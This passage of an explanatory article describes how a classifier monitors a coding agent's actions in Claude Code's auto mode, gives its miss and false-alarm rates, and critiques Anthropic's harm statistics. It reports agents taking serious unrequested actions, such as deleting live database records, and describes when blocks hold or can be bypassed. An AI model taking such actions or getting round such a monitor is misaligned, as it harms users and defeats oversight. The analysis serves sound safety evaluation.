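3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewing model, called the classifier. This includes most shell commands, network requests and actions in connected services.

Auto mode ignores the very broad allow rules described earlier, as well as allow rules for any script a package manager can run, so that none of them can let code skip the third step.

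The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might influence its decisions. By default, it blocks actions such as changing a live system, sending sensitive data externally or permanently destroying files that existed before the session. It allows routine actions, such as installing software the project already lists as a requirement.

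Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to upload code until the user lifts the restriction. But Claude Code doesn't save the restriction as a rule, and it can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a never rule for any limit that must always hold.

Permission given in conversation is narrower and normally covers one action. The user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch of code the agent would overwrite. Some blocks stay in place whatever the user writes. For example, the user can send company secrets to an outside site only by leaving auto mode or running the command themselves.

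When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. The user sees a notification and can approve the blocked action from a list. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and permission requests resume. Approving the requested action turns auto mode back on. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block, according to Anthropic's August announcement.

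The original classifier worked in two stages. A quick first check flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second, slower check of the flagged actions cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. A user who tells the agent to "clean up the PR", for instance, wants a proposed code change tidied but hasn't given permission to overwrite the project's history. Better detection of danger won't fix these misses, because the uncertainty is about what the user meant.

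### Comparing flagged sessions

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm counted as serious if its severity was at least 7, comparable to deleting records from a live database.

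Anthropic found a gap in the same direction at every severity level it tested. The comparison is useful because it uses real work, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference.

The percentages describe only flagged sessions, but users need to know the risk per session, which also depends on how often sessions in each mode are flagged. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions were flagged under manual approval and 300 of 10,000 in auto mode. The published percentages would then imply about six harmful sessions under manual approval and seven in auto mode. Auto mode's advantage disappears if its sessions are more than 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. They might be, since longer runs contain more actions that could trigger a flag, but Anthropic hasn't published the rates. The percentages also leave out harm in sessions that nobody flagged.

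Users also chose their own mode, so the gap could reflect differences in the work they did in each. Suppose serious harm occurred in 9% of flagged sessions involving live systems, whichever mode people used, and never in other work. If 70% of the flagged manual sessions and 27% of the flagged auto sessions involved live systems, the rates of serious harm would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the mode had no effect. Equally, if people gave agents riskier jobs in auto mode, the published gap would understate that mode's benefit.

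Anthropic may already have the data for a better comparison, because its August change of default initially excluded Enterprise customers. Researchers could randomly sample all sessions, flagged or not, from before and after the change and check whether serious harm decreased more on the plans where the default changed. They would have to include everyone on those plans, even people who returned to manual approval, because excluding them would again let users' own choice of mode bias the comparison.
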